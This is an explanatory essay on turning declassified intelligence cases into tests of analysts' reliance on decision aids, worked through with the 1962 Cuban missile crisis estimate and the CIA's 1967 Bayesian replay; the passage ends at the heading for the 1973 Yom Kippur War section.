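# Declassified intelligence cases with known outcomes as tests of reliance on decision aids

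## How a past intelligence case becomes a test of reliance

Intelligence analysts work out what foreign governments and armed groups are doing, or are about to do, from reports that are incomplete and sometimes deceptive. A decision aid is any tool, from a simple formula to a language model, that gives an analyst a judgement or weighs evidence for them. Whether it improves the work depends both on the tool and on whether the analyst follows its good advice and overrules its bad advice without being told which is which. To test how well analysts do this, researchers need questions with known answers, and few of these come from live intelligence work. One proposal is to use old cases that governments have since declassified and whose outcomes historians know. Researchers would rebuild the file as it stood before the outcome, give it to analysts along with an aid, and observe what they do.

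Reliance is acting on an aid's advice, and researchers measure it by what people do, not by how much they say they trust the aid. Trust and reliance can easily differ. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, points out that a person can report high trust in a system mainly because it tends to agree with them. A person can also distrust a system and have to use it anyway. Appropriate reliance is following the aid when it is right and keeping one's own judgement when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance.

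### Why live questions are a poor test

All of these definitions depend on whether the aid was right, so applying them requires knowing the correct answer. In most reliance experiments, the experimenter already knows it. Participants in the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, for example, identified birds, judged hotel reviews or found their way through mazes. In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, which leaves open how a trained analyst treats advice about an ambiguous troop movement.

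Most intelligence organisations do not track how their forecasts turn out, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021). US agencies have never systematically scored the accuracy of their estimates, according to *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014); they grade how well analysts write and source their reports, and they hold post-mortems on conspicuous mistakes. Analysts often defend this practice. In *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010) list objections they heard to measuring accuracy, including that nobody will ever learn whether many of the forecast events took place, and that a warning may prompt policymakers to prevent the event, making a good forecast look bad.

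The first objection is weaker than it seems. Lehner and colleagues themselves had subject experts judge whether 144 forecast events from ten published products had occurred. Two of those products were the declassified key judgments of National Intelligence Estimates, the joint assessments of the US agencies. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that agencies could score their estimates without much change to how they work. It is therefore safer to say that most intelligence judgements go unchecked than that they cannot be checked.

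In a reliance experiment, a researcher who shows an analyst advice on a live question may wait years to find out whether the advice was good, and may never find out. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) names prompt, unambiguous feedback as the central condition for learning to judge well, and cites weather forecasters and expert bridge players as people who get it. An old case can provide this feedback because its outcome is already known.

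### Rebuilding the case

A test built from a past intelligence case combines the format of a reliance experiment with some precautions from forecast scoring. The first step is to choose a case in which what happened, or what was true, is now firmly established, and for which enough documents have been released to show what information analysts had at the time. In an invented example, the army of a country called Arvia is holding exercises near its border with Toren and will invade some days later.

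Next the builder fixes the cutoff date, after which no new information may enter the case. The date affects how strongly the evidence points to the outcome. Two weeks before the invasion the file might hold only routine reports, while on the eve of it the tanks may be fuelled and the embassy staff gone. A day that mattered at the time, such as the deadline for a real estimate, is a better choice than a day picked for its distance from the disaster, which already hints at the outcome.

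The next step is to assemble the evidence file, the set of reports that participants receive, limited to what analysts could have seen by the cutoff date. Each report has at least three dates: when the event happened, when a source reported it, and when the report reached the desk. The last date determines whether the report is included. A message intercepted on Monday but not translated until the following week stays out of a file that closes on Friday. The file also has to include dull and misleading reports, because choosing only the warnings that later proved important would rely on hindsight.

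The builder also has to write a precise question, which is difficult. Lehner and colleagues took a line from a 2007 estimate on Iraq, which judged that outside actors were "not likely to be a major driver of violence". Five reviewers agreed fairly closely on the probability this wording implied, with answers from 70 to 85 per cent. But when two subject experts judged whether the forecast had come true, one called it definitely false and the other could not answer. The problem is common. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports and could code only 2,013 as probabilities. In the invented case, "Is Arvia a threat to Toren?" would be useless because it is too vague, so the builder could instead ask "Will Arvian ground forces cross the border within fourteen days of the cutoff date?"

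The participant reads the file and gives a first judgement alone, then sees the aid's advice and gives a final judgement. Without the first judgement, if an analyst agreed with the advice, nobody could tell whether the advice had any effect. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces this approach to measurement to older research on human advice, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and decides what to do with the advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis used two or more steps in this way.

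Some of the advice has to be wrong so that the test can show whether people resist bad advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) reports a medical experiment that used 30 correct and 30 incorrect diagnoses from each of two models, although the better model was right about 82 per cent of the time in testing. Builders of a historical case can run a real aid on the file and use whatever advice it produces, or they can write the advice themselves, as researchers did in some form in about a third of the experiments in the review. Scripted advice guarantees some errors but is less realistic. A real aid must also be limited to information available by the cutoff date, which is difficult if it is a language model trained on later accounts of the case.

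Scoring comes last. In the study by Lehner and colleagues, the experts who decided whether each event had occurred never saw the original forecasts or the probabilities that reviewers had assigned to them. Whoever decides the correct answer to a rebuilt case should likewise do so without seeing the participants' answers or the aid's output.

### Two shares and a weight

For questions with a right and a wrong answer, two measures carry most of the load. Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced them in 2023, and both count only trials in which the analyst and the aid started out on different sides:

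$$\text{Relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{trials with first answer wrong, advice right, final answer right}}{\text{trials with first answer wrong, advice right}}$$

$$\text{Relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{trials with first answer right, advice wrong, final answer right}}{\text{trials with first answer right, advice wrong}}$$

Relative AI reliance is the share of trials in which the analyst switches to the aid's advice, out of those where the analyst was initially wrong and the aid was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the analyst keeps the original answer, out of those where the analyst was initially right and the aid was wrong. A perfect score is 1 on both. Both measures exclude trials in which the analyst and the aid agreed from the start because, as *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) explains, these trials give no clear sign of reliance either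 way. Each one uses up a case without measuring reliance, which is a problem when cases are scarce.

Neither score is very informative without the other. An analyst who never changes an answer scores 1 on relative self-reliance and 0 on relative AI reliance, while one who always follows the aid scores the reverse. An experiment by von Felten and colleagues shows a less extreme case of the first pattern. Forty-six lay participants diagnosed colds, influenza and dengue fever with two tools, one of them trained on data with far too many dengue cases. Their relative self-reliance was 0.75 with this skewed tool and 0.58 with the balanced one, but their relative AI reliance was only 0.12 with the skewed tool, compared with 0.55. The higher self-reliance score was not an improvement, because participants were largely ignoring the skewed tool and so rejected its good advice along with the bad.

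Measuring only accuracy would not reveal whether an analyst is simply copying the aid. An analyst who always copies an aid that is right nine times in ten will also be right nine times in ten, without showing any ability to spot its errors.

Intelligence judgements usually come as probabilities, and there a switch from wrong to right may never happen. An analyst moves from 20 per cent to 35 and stops. The usual measure for this is the weight of advice:

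$$\text{Weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final judgement} - \text{first judgement}}{\text{advice} - \text{first judgement}}$$

A weight of advice of 0 means the analyst did not move, 0.5 means they moved halfway towards the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, note that values below 0 and above 1 are possible, since people sometimes move away from advice or overshoot it, and that the ratio becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first judgement. For example, if an analyst starts at 20 per cent, hears 22, rethinks the case and settles on 30, the weight of advice is 5, which makes no sense as a measure of influence. If the advice is exactly 20, the formula divides by zero. In a forecasting game with 69 participants, Liu and Sinchaisri left out rounds where the advice was less than five units from the first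 judgement, and capped the ratios at 0 and 1. The averages barely changed when they tried other thresholds. A researcher with a handful of historical cases can't count on results this stable, and would do better to make sure in advance that the advice is far from most analysts' likely first judgements.

The weight of advice also measures only how much the advice influenced the person's answer. A weight of 0.8 is good if the advice was good. The researcher therefore has to calculate the weight separately for right and wrong advice, which requires defining "right" when the answer is a probability.

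### Right by which standard?

Answers in the test could be judged against three standards. The known outcome is what happened. The warranted judgement is the conclusion, and the degree of confidence in it, that the evidence available at the cutoff date supported, whatever happened afterwards. The official verdict is what a commission, inquiry or internal post-mortem said the analysts got right or wrong.

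The invented border crisis shows how the three standards can disagree about the same answer. Suppose the file shows that Arvia has held the same exercise every spring for four years and sent its troops home each time, but one agent with no track record reports an order to attack. An analyst starts at a 20 per cent chance of invasion, the aid advises 75, and the analyst moves to 25, a weight of advice of 0.09. Nine days later Arvia invades. Judged by the known outcome, the aid was on the right side and the analyst should have adopted its figure in full. But suppose experienced analysts who read the same file without knowing the ending also put the chance at 25 per cent. Judged by this warranted estimate, the analyst gave the advice the right weight, and the aid was overconfident and lucky. Suppose also that a commission of inquiry concludes that the desk should have put the chance at 50 per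 cent. Judged by that official verdict, the aid's figure was too high and the analyst moved too little; a weight of about 0.55 would have been correct.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes the general case against grading reliance by outcome. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications on which an AI gives identical advice. One borrower defaults and the other repays. Under outcome grading, following the advice is appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told them apart. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which following the aid is appropriate when one should expect it to do better than oneself. This is close to the idea of a warranted judgement, but it concerns the likely quality of the adviser. An analyst can have good reason to defer to a strong aid even when it has misread the particular file.

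Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, also hold that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a proper statistical basis and can lead to contradictions. Their alternative compares people with a rational decision-maker who faces the same task, and separates two losses that the simple measures combine. An analyst may give the aid the wrong weight in general, or may fail to tell from the evidence in which cases it deserves more. In the border crisis, the analyst who stays at 25 per cent gets the same score whether they weighed the untested agent with care or just ignore machines.

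Over hundreds of trials, the luck in outcomes tends to even out, so grading by outcome fairly measures which analysts use advice well. Lehner and colleagues defend the scoring of forecasts on this basis, since they aim to draw general conclusions across many products, not to judge any single one. But historical cases are few, and many became famous because something surprising happened. On a set of famous surprises graded by outcome, any analyst who believes alarming advice will score well.

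The warranted judgement avoids this, but no archive contains it, so somebody has to produce it. The obvious method is to have a panel read the file without knowing the outcome. If the panel's answers vary from 10 to 70 per cent, the file supports a range of judgements, and the scoring should accept any answer within it. An official verdict is already in print, often written by people who saw more of the secret record than any outsider will, but they wrote it after the event. The outcome has its faults too, but it depends least on anyone's opinion. There is therefore a good argument for recording all three standards and closely examining the cases where they disagree.

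### What declassified records leave out

A warranted judgement depends on the quality of the file behind it, and the file has to come from what governments have released. Keeley (2024), a retired member of the CIA's History Staff, explains in the guide *Understanding US Intelligence Records* that many documents called "declassified" have only been "redacted and released", which means officials have blacked out passages that might expose a source or a method of collection. Those are often the passages an analyst would want most. If the description of a source is blacked out, for example, an analyst can't tell whether "A source reports that the order has been given" came from a general's aide or from someone who had briefly met one.

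The larger gap is in raw reports, the single-source accounts from an agent, an intercept or a photograph that analysts combine to reach a view. Keeley writes that most of those from the 1970s onward remain classified, as do the majority of earlier ones. Governments release finished analysis more readily because it reveals less about sources. A finished paper might reduce a report of two or three pages to two or three lines. This is a serious problem for someone rebuilding a case, because participants who read finished analysis see the original analysts' conclusions and the evidence selected to support them. If those analysts thought an attack unlikely, the file will favor that view, and a participant who rejects an aid's warning may only be deferring to them.

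Some of what analysts knew left few written records. Briefings took place up and down the chain of command, but evidence of particular briefings is hard to find. Telephone calls and, later, emails are almost impossible to obtain. Agencies also routinely destroyed some records, with the permission of the National Archives, and misfiled others.

A document with the right date may never have reached the person whose job the participant is doing, and the agencies did not design their distribution systems to record each reader of each report. Keeley mentions that even the CIA's chief historian, with full clearance, often could not establish whether George Marshall, the wartime army chief and later secretary of state, had seen a given piece of intelligence. His own advice to historians is to worry less about this, because anything important would have reached the officials who needed it. That may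 be reasonable for writing history, but it is risky for building an evidence file, because the file could include reports the analysts never had and make their judgement look worse than it was.

Gaps in the declassified record can bias a case in either direction. An analyst who resisted a correct warning looks prudent if the file omits a decisive intercept that is still secret, and obtuse if it omits the forty false alarms that came before the warning. Governments have released some of the histories that cleared insiders wrote for their own agencies, and these can help a builder see what is missing. But the insiders knew how events had ended, so their histories can guide the choice of documents but cannot go into the file. A builder should at least list the known gaps and try the file on a few readers with and without a disputed report. If one document that analysts may or may not have seen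 moves the panel's judgement from 25 to 60 per cent, the case is a poor test of reliance.

Even a complete file would leave three difficulties. Participants, and the models inside some aids, may recognise the case and answer from memory. Hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more foreseeable once one knows it, can affect the person who selects the documents and the judges who score the answers. Historians and former officials also often dispute the official findings about what analysts should have concluded, so a researcher who scores answers against those findings is taking a side in the dispute.

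## Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union was sending arms and men to Cuba on a scale it had never tried there before. On 19 September the American intelligence agencies judged that it was unlikely to send missiles able to reach deep into the United States, but the first such missiles had probably already arrived. American photographs revealed them in mid-October, and the crisis that followed was probably the most dangerous of the Cold War. In 1967 the CIA put the old evidence through a formula and came out close to the same wrong answer. The US government has since released the estimate, secret reviews of it and an account of the 1967 exercise, which gives test builders an unusually full record.

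### What analysts had on 19 September

CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), the agencies' joint Special National Intelligence Estimate (SNIE 85-3-62), judged that the main purpose of the Soviet shipments was to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. It added that Moscow might later be tempted to send light bombers, submarines or more short-range missiles. According to the estimate, medium- and intermediate-range ballistic missiles, which could hit American cities, would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, but a submarine base was more likely. The estimate judged either step out of keeping with Soviet practice, because it would carry a far greater risk of a clash with the United States than Soviet leaders had accepted before.

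These conclusions give no numerical probability, so anyone who wants to score the estimate must first choose one. Kent chaired the Board of National Estimates, the CIA office that produced the estimate. In *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), he recalled its wording as "highly unlikely".

Lehman (1962) traced the evidence almost day by day in *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, an internal CIA review written eight weeks after the estimate. On 9 August the agency told President Kennedy that about 32 ships were involved in the shipments and that at least half were probably carrying arms. On 29 August a U-2 spy plane photographed at least seven sites for SA-2 anti-aircraft missiles. A flight on 5 September found more SA-2 sites, and analysts also identified fighter jets and a coastal-defence missile site. A government afraid of invasion would want all these weapons, and the Soviet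 Union had already supplied SA-2s to Indonesia, Egypt and Iraq.

There were also reports of bigger missiles, but such reports had been unreliable. CIA files held 211 reports from before 1 January 1962 of missiles or missile-related activity in Cuba, all false or mistaken. Between the end of May and 5 October, the agency's photographic interpreters checked another 138 raw reports. Only three described missile activity that the known defensive weapons could not explain, and the photographs contradicted all three.

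The good reports became available just after the estimate of 19 September. On 12 September an observer in Havana saw a convoy carrying long objects under canvas. When questioned, he said they resembled the SS-4, a Soviet medium-range missile, and the CIA circulated his account on 21 September. Another observer saw a convoy heading towards San Cristóbal, west of Havana, on 17 September, and that report arrived on 27 September. An agent reported a remark made on 9 September about mobile ramps for intermediate-range rockets, and the CIA circulated the report on 20 September. A file that closes on 19 September should therefore leave out all three reports, even though they describe what was seen or said before then.

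By 3 October CIA analysts had matched the two convoy sightings and asked for photographs of the San Cristóbal area. According to Holland (2005), in *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*, a U-2 crossed the area on 14 October and took 928 photographs in six minutes. The following afternoon an interpreter announced that there were medium-range missiles in Cuba, and Kennedy learned of them on 16 October.

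The case file for early October is harder to reconstruct than the one for September. From mid-August, CIA analysts had orders not to publish anything about missile bases until photo interpreters had checked it, and a wider ban on publishing reports of offensive weapons followed in September. Lehman found that no intelligence publication had mentioned the suspicions about San Cristóbal before the U-2 flight. A case file based on the finished intelligence reports from those weeks would therefore omit the evidence that led to the flight.

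### The CIA's replay

*A Theorem for Prediction*, by the CIA analyst Jack Zlotnick, describes the 1967 exercise. The agency's Office of Current Intelligence had borrowed the idea from psychologists at the University of Michigan and elsewhere. In one of the psychologists' experiments, students drew poker chips from a box to work out whether it was 60 per cent red or 40 per cent red. After 12 reds and 8 blues, the odds on the mostly red box should be about 5 to 1. Students moved their estimates in the right direction but not far enough. The gap was wider in a mock intelligence problem, where people whose own ratings of the evidence implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war typically gave odds of 2 to 1.

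The aid was meant to fix this by splitting the work. The analyst judges each item of evidence separately, and the formula adds the judgements up. It is Bayes' theorem, a standard rule for revising probabilities, written for odds:

$$R = P \times L$$

P is the odds on a hypothesis before the new evidence and R is the odds after it. L, the likelihood ratio, is how much more probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true than if its rival were. Intelligence reports may be invented, so the CIA added a reliability rating, r, for the chance that a report is accurate:

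$$R = P \times L^{r}$$

A rating of 1 leaves the evidence at full strength. A rating of 0 cancels it, since any number raised to the power 0 is 1. (Reports that mistake one event for another need a messier formula, which Zlotnick leaves out.)

The replay compared the hypothesis that the Soviet Union would soon ship strategic missiles to Cuba with the hypothesis that it would not, despite the sharp rise in military aid. The starting odds, for January 1962, were 10 to 1 against missiles. Moscow had never sent strategic missiles to any foreign country, and photography had failed to confirm more than 200 earlier reports of missiles on the island.

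Zlotnick prints two of the evidence entries in full, which is enough to work the formula by hand. One covers friction between Havana and Moscow. Castro had removed a veteran Communist from the party leadership, had reportedly complained in private about the "men of Moscow", and had a brother who came home from a Soviet visit without the usual ceremony. A Soviet government about to entrust Cuba with strategic missiles would be a little less likely to have such quarrels, so the entry has a likelihood ratio of 1 to 1.2 and a reliability of 0.8:

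$$\frac{1}{10} \times \left(\frac{1}{1.2}\right)^{0.8} \approx 0.1 \times 0.864 = 0.0864$$

The odds against missiles lengthen from 10 to 1 to about 11.6 to 1. The other entry concerns a Cuban official, Che Guevara by one account, who described the NATO countries as a belt of bases around the Soviet Union and said that in September Cuba would be "the buckle in this belt". That fits missiles better than it fits other military aid, so the likelihood ratio is 1.5 to 1, but the source was doubtful and the reliability is only 0.5:

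$$0.0864 \times 1.5^{0.5} \approx 0.0864 \times 1.225 \approx 0.106$$

Together, the two entries raise the probability of missiles from 9.1 per cent to 9.6 per cent, or odds of about 9.4 to 1 against.

With all the evidence entered, the odds were 3 to 1 against missiles in mid-September and even by the end of the first week of October. To move the odds from 10 to 1 against to 3 to 1 against, the evidence had to multiply the odds in favor by 3.3. About six reports as strong as the "buckle" one would be enough, if no other evidence pointed against missiles.

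Zlotnick concluded that the calculation supported the published estimate. This was a little generous, because odds of 3 to 1 against mean a 25 per cent chance of missiles, which few people would call "highly unlikely". His emphasis on the trend was better justified, because the odds against missiles were falling quickly and later fell even faster.

The ratings were opinions, and modest changes to them greatly affect the result. Rating each of the six imaginary "buckle" reports at 2 to 1 instead of 1.5 to 1, with reliability still at 0.5, brings the mid-September odds to 5 to 4 against, a 44 per cent chance of missiles. The starting odds matter even more. If the analysts had begun at 3 to 1 against, the same evidence would have made missiles slightly more likely than not by mid-September, whereas a start at 100 to 1 against would still have left the odds at 30 to 1 against. Zlotnick recognized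 this problem. The formula counts events rather than reports, so ten accounts of one convoy do not count ten times, and despite all the effort put into collection, there were few separate events to enter. He thought the most an analyst could honestly offer might be how far the odds had moved since the start. For real use, he recommended several passes with different sets of ratings.

Refugees' sightings of missiles were the hardest evidence to assess. An analyst who doubts that Moscow would send missiles will rate such a sighting as unreliable, and so count that doubt as evidence. Zlotnick avoided this by asking only how much more likely such unconfirmed reports would be if missiles were coming than if they were not, without judging whether any sighting was true.

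Hypothesis one, that the Soviet Union "will soon ship" missiles, would need rewording before use in a test. It was out of date by mid-September, since Lehman put the first arrivals between 7 and 15 September. A participant who guessed that the missiles were already in Cuba would have no right answer to give. The question "Will there be Soviet medium- or intermediate-range missiles in Cuba on 15 October?" avoids this problem.

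### Should an analyst have followed the formula?

A participant in a reliance experiment might read the file as it stood on 19 September, estimate a 60 per cent chance of missiles, and keep that estimate after seeing the formula's 25 per cent. Judged by the known outcome, this is good reliance. But if the evidence available then warranted 25 per cent, the participant ignored sound advice and was right by luck.

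Another participant starts at 5 per cent, roughly where the agencies were, and moves up to 25. Yes-or-no scoring excludes this trial because the participant and the aid both began with "no missiles". Yet the advice plainly helped, since the participant's error, measured by the squared distance from what happened, fell from 0.90 to 0.56. If 25 per cent was the warranted judgement, the final answer was exactly right. Whether the formula's September advice was good therefore depends partly on the analyst's starting estimate. It would have moved an analyst who already thought missiles likely further from the truth, but brought one who thought them very unlikely closer to it. By the end of the first week of October the advice was 50 per cent, which yes-or-no scoring cannot classify as right or wrong.

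The CIA's 1967 exercise compared the formula's odds with a published estimate. It did not test whether seeing those odds changed analysts' minds. The people who set the ratings knew that the missiles had come, which could have affected the result in either direction. Someone who did not know what arrived in Cuba that September might have found the "buckle" remark less ominous and given it a lower ratio. But a CIA office was checking a CIA estimate, and it could easily have justified ratings that excused old colleagues. Agreement between the formula and the estimate is therefore weak evidence that the estimate was reasonable.

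Zlotnick knew the danger of hindsight but still argued for replaying history in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, a paper he gave at a conference in June 1970. Testing the formula on current events avoids hindsight, but events usually change little from day to day, so researchers would wait a long time for the rare surprises that warning analysts most need to catch. With a replay, researchers can choose a case that contains such a surprise. Zlotnick required them to read the old estimates to find out how analysts interpreted the evidence at the time, and to base the likelihood ratios on those interpretations and not on what everyone has learned since. This is good advice but hard to follow, because the estimators of 1962 weighed the evidence as a whole and did not leave a rating for each item.

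The same paper contains an example that would suit a reliance test better than the September odds. Kennedy warned publicly several times in 1962 that the United States would take a grave view of strategic missiles in Cuba. Someone applying the formula mechanically might raise the odds, reasoning that a president is more likely to issue such warnings if missiles are on their way. But Kennedy meant the warnings to deter Moscow, so if they had any effect, they should have lowered the odds. An aid that made this mistake would be wrong for a reason visible in the file, so a participant could catch it without knowing the outcome, which nobody could have done with the September odds.

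### Kent's defence and its critics

Sherman Kent argued that although the estimate was wrong, the evidence could not have supported a better one. The CIA's inspector general had reviewed more than a thousand reports from human observers and found eight that could be linked to offensive missiles. Kent thought two or three of these should have "stopped the clock", but none had arrived by 19 September. Without direct evidence, the estimators had looked at how Soviet leaders had behaved in earlier crises, found them cautious, and assumed that those leaders understood how Americans felt about Cuba. On that basis, putting missiles there looked like a blunder, and Kent wrote that "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake".

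Kent also defended the decision not to revise the estimate in early October. He thought the new reports would have justified only softening "highly unlikely" and adding a sentence or two about a possible threat, which would not have moved anyone in government to emergency action. But in the replay, the raters of 1967 put the odds at even by then, and a shift from "highly unlikely" to even odds in three weeks would have been striking. Kent may have been too protective of his paper, or the raters may have given too much weight to reports they knew to be true.

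Kent told critics who wanted the estimators to assume the worst that an analyst who always predicts disaster will soon lose his audience or frighten it into a bad decision. He also took some comfort from the outcome of the crisis, because Washington reacted strongly to the missiles, as the estimators had expected, and Khrushchev backed down. Coffey was not persuaded. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis Redux*, a 2013 review in the CIA's journal, he pointed out that Kennedy had secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey as part of the settlement, so Kent may have misjudged even his own side. More broadly, Coffey argued that the analysts overrated American influence. They assumed that Khrushchev would hold back if he understood Washington's objections, but he had other reasons to act and expected to present the missiles as an accomplished fact.

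Lehman had taken a position between Kent and the critics soon after the events. He called the judgement about Soviet willingness to take risks gravely in error, but agreed that on 19 September nobody had evidence of medium-range missiles on the way. He thought the estimators had given too little weight to evidence they did have. Soviet military aid usually arrived slowly and included training for local crews, but the shipments to Cuba were coming fast and Soviet personnel were very probably manning the new sites. The Soviets had also acted boldly that August, when six submarines with Soviet crews went on war patrols under nominal Indonesian command during Indonesia's confrontation with the Dutch over West New Guinea.

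John McCone, the director of the CIA, did predict the missiles. He raised the possibility with other officials in August and kept raising it in September, in cables sent from his honeymoon. He could not see why Moscow would build such expensive SA-2 air defences unless it had something to hide from the U-2s. The estimators rejected this argument and did not mention it in their paper. McCone's prediction was correct, but according to the Soviet planners whom Holland cites, the SA-2s were there to protect the missiles from air attack, and Khrushchev trusted camouflage to hide them. An experimenter who used McCone's argument as the aid's advice and graded participants by outcome would reward them for accepting a correct conclusion drawn from a partly mistaken premise. Grading by the evidence available at the time would not fully solve this problem, because the premise was then a sensible guess.

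Michael Douglas Smith's *The Perils of Analysis* (2007) reviewed Kent's defence in the same CIA journal more than forty years later. Smith accepted that the analysts had asked the right question and had considered missiles before dismissing them. He objected that they never tested the assumption behind their judgement, that Moscow understood how angry Americans were about Castro. In his view, they imagined a Soviet leader who reasoned like a rational Western decision-maker. He thought they should have stated the assumption openly, presented the missile scenario as a serious alternative and used a structured technique such as Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which rates each piece of evidence against several explanations. He conceded that it was debatable whether checking the assumption would have changed their view of Khrushchev.

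Apart from McCone, the two camps disagree less about the September evidence than their tone suggests. Lehman and Smith in effect criticise the estimators for being too sure of themselves, but neither argues that the file made missiles more likely than not. Both would probably have accepted an estimate of about 25 per cent, as in the replay, with a clear statement that the probability was rising. Kent might have signed it reluctantly. That estimate is therefore a reasonable first guess at the warranted judgement, until a panel that doesn't know the outcome can supply a better one.

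### The missing photographs

Another argument is about why the photographs came so late. On 10 September, after one U-2 had strayed over Soviet territory and another had gone down over China, Secretary of State Dean Rusk and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, pressed the CIA to change its plans. The agency had proposed two long flights over the parts of Cuba it had not yet covered. It got four short ones that avoided the SA-2 sites, behind which the missiles were being installed. Two of the four stayed over international waters. Planes also flew only when the forecast was for less than 25 per cent cloud, and Lehman counted 20 days of bad weather in the 26 it took to finish the programme. No flight photographed the area around San Cristóbal for 45 days.

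Holland argued that this "photo gap" mattered more than the bad estimate, because a government can make sure it looks for evidence of a gamble even though analysts cannot reliably predict one. Raymond Garthoff, a leading historian of the crisis, thought that finding the missiles a week or two earlier would have changed little. Holland answered that a delay was the more worrying possibility. If the first sighting had come a week or ten days later, it would have coincided with a judgement that some missiles were ready to fire. Coffey asked why scholars should spend much time on an intelligence failure that in the end did not happen.

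The gap in reconnaissance flights over western Cuba does little to explain the September estimate, whichever account of the gap is right. Recognisable missile equipment reached San Cristóbal on 17 September at the earliest, two days before the estimate, so even in perfect weather a flight would have helped only if it had passed over within those two days. The gap matters a good deal for a test with a cutoff date in early October. Few if any of the CIA analysts working on Cuba were cleared to know where the planes were going, and they did not know that the flights were avoiding the west of the island.

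Knowledge of the flight paths affects what analysts and officials could reasonably conclude from a lack of photographs. If a clear picture of an area would show missiles 80 per cent of the time when they were there and never when they weren't, a clear picture without missiles multiplies the odds on missiles by 0.2, turning even odds into 5 to 1 against. If no plane has flown over the area, the lack of a picture leaves the odds unchanged. An analyst who wrongly believed that the flights had covered the west had some reason to be reassured, while an official who had seen the flight paths had none. The test's builder has to decide which of these people the participant is playing. Giving the flight paths to the aid but not the participant would make a fair test of reliance on a better-informed adviser, but the participant's own file would no longer show whether the advice was right.

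The gap in photographs also shaped the official verdicts. Holland, in *The Politics of Postmortems*, compared four secret reviews of the same events. The two written inside the CIA, Lehman's and the inspector general's, largely agreed on the facts and what they meant. All the agencies' joint review glossed over the lack of photographs. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, concluded that the country had come close to disaster and blamed the CIA alone, although the White House and the State Department had pushed for the restrictions. Holland concluded that the findings depended on who was writing and for whom. A researcher scoring participants against "the official verdict" on Cuba would have to pick one of the four, and that choice would determine whether an analyst who stayed calm in early October was at fault.

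### Warheads that nobody found

We have known since October 1962 that Soviet strategic missiles reached Cuba. The answers to other questions about the deployment have been revised, some of them thirty years later.

In a joint evaluation dated 28 October 1962, CIA (1962) reported that all 24 medium-range launchers were believed to be operational, and that there was growing evidence of plans for a nuclear warhead bunker at each launch site. No one had found a warhead. Kennedy kept asking where the warheads were, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Photographs That Prevented World War III*, and the photographic interpreters eventually settled on a guarded facility near the port of Mariel. The bunkers were actually at Bejucal and Managua, and National Security Archive (2008) published pictures showing that the CIA had photographed both places many times without recognising them.

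At a conference in Havana in January 1992, the Soviet delegation disclosed that nine short-range nuclear weapons had been deployed in Cuba in 1962 for use against an American invasion, Stars and Stripes (1992) reported on 23 January. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said he had never imagined it in his "wildest dreams". The claim met some caution at first. A letter in The New York Review of Books that year pointed out how much the history of the crisis would have to change "if accurate". Documents have since confirmed that the Soviets deployed such weapons, and in much larger numbers. National Security Archive (2013) counted 98 short-range warheads: 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for Luna battlefield rockets and 6 bombs for aircraft. The 36 warheads for the medium-range missiles had arrived on 4 October, ten days before the U-2 flight. American intelligence detected none of these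 warheads at the time.

A researcher building a test case in 1985 with a cutoff date of 26 October 1962 might have asked whether Soviet troops in Cuba had nuclear weapons they could use against a landing. American photographs had shown Luna launchers by 25 October, and the Luna could carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so a decision aid might well have answered yes. The accepted answer in 1985 was no, so a participant who first answered no and kept that answer would have been scored as rejecting wrong advice. Since 1992 the accepted answer has been yes, and the same response to the same file counts as rejecting right advice. The trial therefore changes from a success on one of the two reliance measures to a failure on the other.

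Other questions would have gone wrong in the same way. The correct answer to "Had every Soviet nuclear warhead left Cuba by the middle of November 1962?" is no, because the short-range warheads stayed until 1 December, and for part of that time the Soviet government planned to leave them there permanently. But yes would have seemed the obvious answer, since Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles. An answer key based on the 1992 press report would have put the number of short-range warheads in Cuba at nine, but the documents now give 98. Sources also still disagree on dates. The National Security Archive has the ship *Aleksandrovsk* sailing for home on 3 November, while Norris (2012), in *Cuban Missile Crisis Nuclear Order of Battle*, gives 5 November.

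Some questions about the crisis may never have an answer that researchers could score responses against. Historians still disagree about whether local commanders had authority to fire the short-range weapons without asking Moscow. The written order granting it exists only as an unsigned draft. General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the deployment, said the defence minister gave the permission orally, and on 27 October Moscow sent a cable forbidding any use without its approval. In a staff study, CIA (1964) judged that on almost every question of Soviet motivation "two or more opinions are possible". Smith, drawing on later scholarship, thought that Khrushchev mainly wanted to save Cuba from invasion and that the strategic balance came second. If so, the September estimate was right about the purpose of the build-up and wrong about how far Khrushchev would go to achieve it. On a test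 question about the purpose, the estimate's answer might have to be marked correct.

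## The Yom Kippur War, 1973

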